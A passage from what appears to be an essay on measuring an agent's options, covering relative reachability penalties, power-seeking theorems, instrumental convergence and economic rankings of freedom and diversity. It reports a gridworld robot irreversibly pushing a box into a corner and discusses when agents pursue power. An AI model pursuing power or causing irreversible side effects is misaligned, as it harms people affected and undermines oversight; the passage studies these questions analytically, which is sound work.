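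Krakovna and colleagues want a general method that doesn't require anyone to choose in advance which features define damage. Averaging equally over all states seems to provide one, but several changes they suggest bring human choices back in. Because the full calculation is practical only in gridworlds, they propose using a set of representative states. They also note that "we often value the reachability of some states much more than others", and suggest learning a weight for each state from human feedback. For large environments, they replace reaching a state exactly with getting close to it, which requires a distance function they don't specify. The weights play the role that the reference measure plays in coverage objectives, and the distance function plays the role of the metric.

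The gridworld experiments support the form of the penalty. In one task, a robot had to move a box out of its way. Under the simple penalty, it pushed the box into a corner, where it was stuck permanently. With relative reachability, the robot took a slightly longer route and left the box where it could still be moved. These grids have few states, and a position in the grid is an obvious unit for counting them, so the experiments don't test how sensitive the penalty is to the list of states.

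A robot can cause damage even if it keeps the number of options constant. Krakovna and colleagues explain that if the robot replaces a dish of sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase, its empowerment (a measure of control based on mutual information) could stay the same even though the sushi is gone. Relative reachability detects the loss because it compares the reachable states one by one.

### Comparisons that survive merging

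In all three rows of the table, breaking a vase is worse than leaving it intact. A robot that leaves the vase intact can still break it later, so it loses nothing by waiting except time. It can reach every state it could reach after breaking the vase, plus others. When one set of reachable states contains another, merging states can make the two sets tie but can't reverse their order. The best ending in the larger set is also at least as good as the best ending in the smaller one, for every reward function. Neither the set of endings behind the courtyard door nor the set behind the storeroom door contains the other, so either can rank higher.

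Splitting states can break this relation if the new details record the past. If states include a log of button presses, a robot that has stayed out of the cupboard can never reach a log that begins with going in. It then has different options from the captive robot, rather than more options.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches the compatible conclusion that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without substantial information about its final goals. Tarsney finds that power better predicts the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. One possible reason is that an agent with near-absolute power could bring about nearly every outcome it could achieve from a weaker position. Even then, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) stresses, power could be useful to an agent's goals without the agent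 pursuing it at the expense of other goals.

### Ranking menus by freedom

Economists faced the same problem when they tried to compare menus of options by how much freedom of choice they offer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms:

- Any two menus with a single option offer equal freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
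- If we add the same new option to two menus, their order stays the same, and so it does if we take the option away again.

If the ranking is also transitive, it must rank menus by their number of options. Menus {a} and {b} offer equal freedom by the first axiom, so {a, c} and {b, c}, which add c to each, do too. In the same way, {b, c} offers as much freedom as {b, d}, and therefore so does {a, c}. Any two pairs therefore offer equal freedom, and the same argument extends to larger menus of equal size. By the second axiom, two options offer more freedom than one, and adding an option to both menus shows that three offer more than two, and so on. Pattanaik and Xu themselves call this counting principle "naive".

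The usual objection, that near-duplicates add little freedom, applies to the third axiom. A menu containing only the courtyard and a menu containing only the storeroom with its dial at 2 offer equal freedom. If we add the storeroom with its dial at 1 to both menus, the axiom requires them to stay equal. But the first menu now offers a choice between two places, and the second only a choice between two dial positions.

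Many economists concluded that a ranking of freedom should also consider preferences. *Notes on Effective Freedom* (2010) compares menus using a set of preference orderings that the chooser might turn out to have. Depending on which orderings are included, this method can rank menus by their best option alone or by Pattanaik and Xu's count.

A vote among possible preferences can reduce to counting options. If we allow every strict ordering of the options and require unanimity, one menu ranks at least as high as another only if it contains all of the other's options, because any missing option comes first in some ordering. If a majority is enough, the menu with more options wins, because it has more options that the other lacks and so is more likely to contain the overall favourite. Turner and colleagues use essentially this vote among shuffled rewards. Near-duplicates affect both votes because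 each includes as many preferences that depend strongly on the dial as preferences that depend on the courtyard.

Instead of counting options, Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, add up the values of all attributes that at least one member of a set has. They were interested in questions such as how to value biodiversity, but the theory also applies to menus. Suppose being in the courtyard and being in the storeroom are attributes worth 1 each, and each dial position is an attribute worth 0.01. The eight storeroom endings then have a diversity of 1.08, compared with 1 for the courtyard. A menu of the courtyard and one dial position scores 2.01, while a menu of two dial positions scores 1.02. Plain counting is the special case in which every option has a single attribute of its own, worth 1.

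The theory also shows a limit of measuring variety by distances between pairs of states, as encoder-based methods do. Nehring and Puppe (2003) note that pairwise dissimilarities determine the diversity of a set only in some cases. For example, suppose a robot can visit three rooms, each containing two tools, and every tool is worth 1. In one building, the rooms contain a hammer and a saw, a saw and a drill, and a drill and a hammer. In another, every room has a hammer, plus a saw, a drill or a file. Any two rooms in either building differ equally, because each has exactly one tool that the other lacks. Yet the three rooms together offer three kinds of tool in the first building and four in the second. Even if an encoder gave every pairwise distance correctly, those distances would not distinguish the two buildings.

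Attributes avoid the problem of near-duplicates, but someone still has to list them and set their values. If the dial opens a safe, for example, a value of 0.01 is far too low.

### Purposes, dynamics or neither

One response is to accept that what counts as an option depends on one's purposes. Eight dial positions are eight options for someone who needs to open a safe, but only one for someone who needs a place to put a broom. On this view, a designer who measures coverage in floor cells is making a legitimate assumption that later tasks will concern location. The calculations for the two doors support this view, since the answer moved from 8/9 towards 1/2 once we specified how similar the dial positions were for the later tasks. Gallow makes the related point that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends, we can't tell what would count as power for an agent whose ends we don't know.

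This view is testable only if designers name the purposes in advance, because almost any policy has the best possible coverage in some coordinate that they could pick afterwards. It would count against the view if agents trained to cover a description chosen for certain tasks did no better at those tasks than agents trained on a description chosen with no tasks in mind. So far, the evidence supports the view. Agents did worse when Tam and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer divided the states in ways that suited the tasks.

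Others hold that the agent's implementation and the task's dynamics determine the model, leaving no choice about how to represent states. *MDPs are not subjective* makes this argument in response to the worry that what we call one state might really be "a million different states" that look alike to us, which would change what the power-seeking theorems predict. The argument is convincing for predicting what a given agent will do. If the agent's program can't distinguish the million states, neither its rewards nor its choices can depend on the differences.

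The reply is less useful to a designer who is still deciding what to build. Giving the robot a camera that can read the dial changes the implementation and therefore the number of options, even though the doors, the dial and the robot's motors stay the same. To show that the dynamics alone determine which door leaves more options, someone would need a method that ranks the doors the same way with and without the dial on the list, using only the transition probabilities and without knowing which tasks matter. The lists with and without the dial are evidence against the view, as are any two lists that both predict the robot's future correctly but rank its choices differently. The view is strongest when one set of reachable states contains the other. Temporal distance also partly supports it, but depends on the designer's choice of actions and time step.

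The most sceptical position is that coverage does not measure options at all. Options depend on what would happen if the agent acted differently, which a record of its actual visits does not show. The random dial and the comparison between the hall and the ring both support this position. On this view, maximising coverage is a way to collect varied data, and success at that does not indicate how free the agent is.

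The bound on entropy counts against the strictest version of this position, because an agent can't visit many states unless it can reach many. Stronger evidence would be a coverage score that predicted, across many environments, how well agents could do on tasks that nobody had in mind when choosing the coordinates. Existing results don't show this, since researchers have tested METRA's skills mainly on reaching places, and many entropy methods brought no benefit in the game Craftax.
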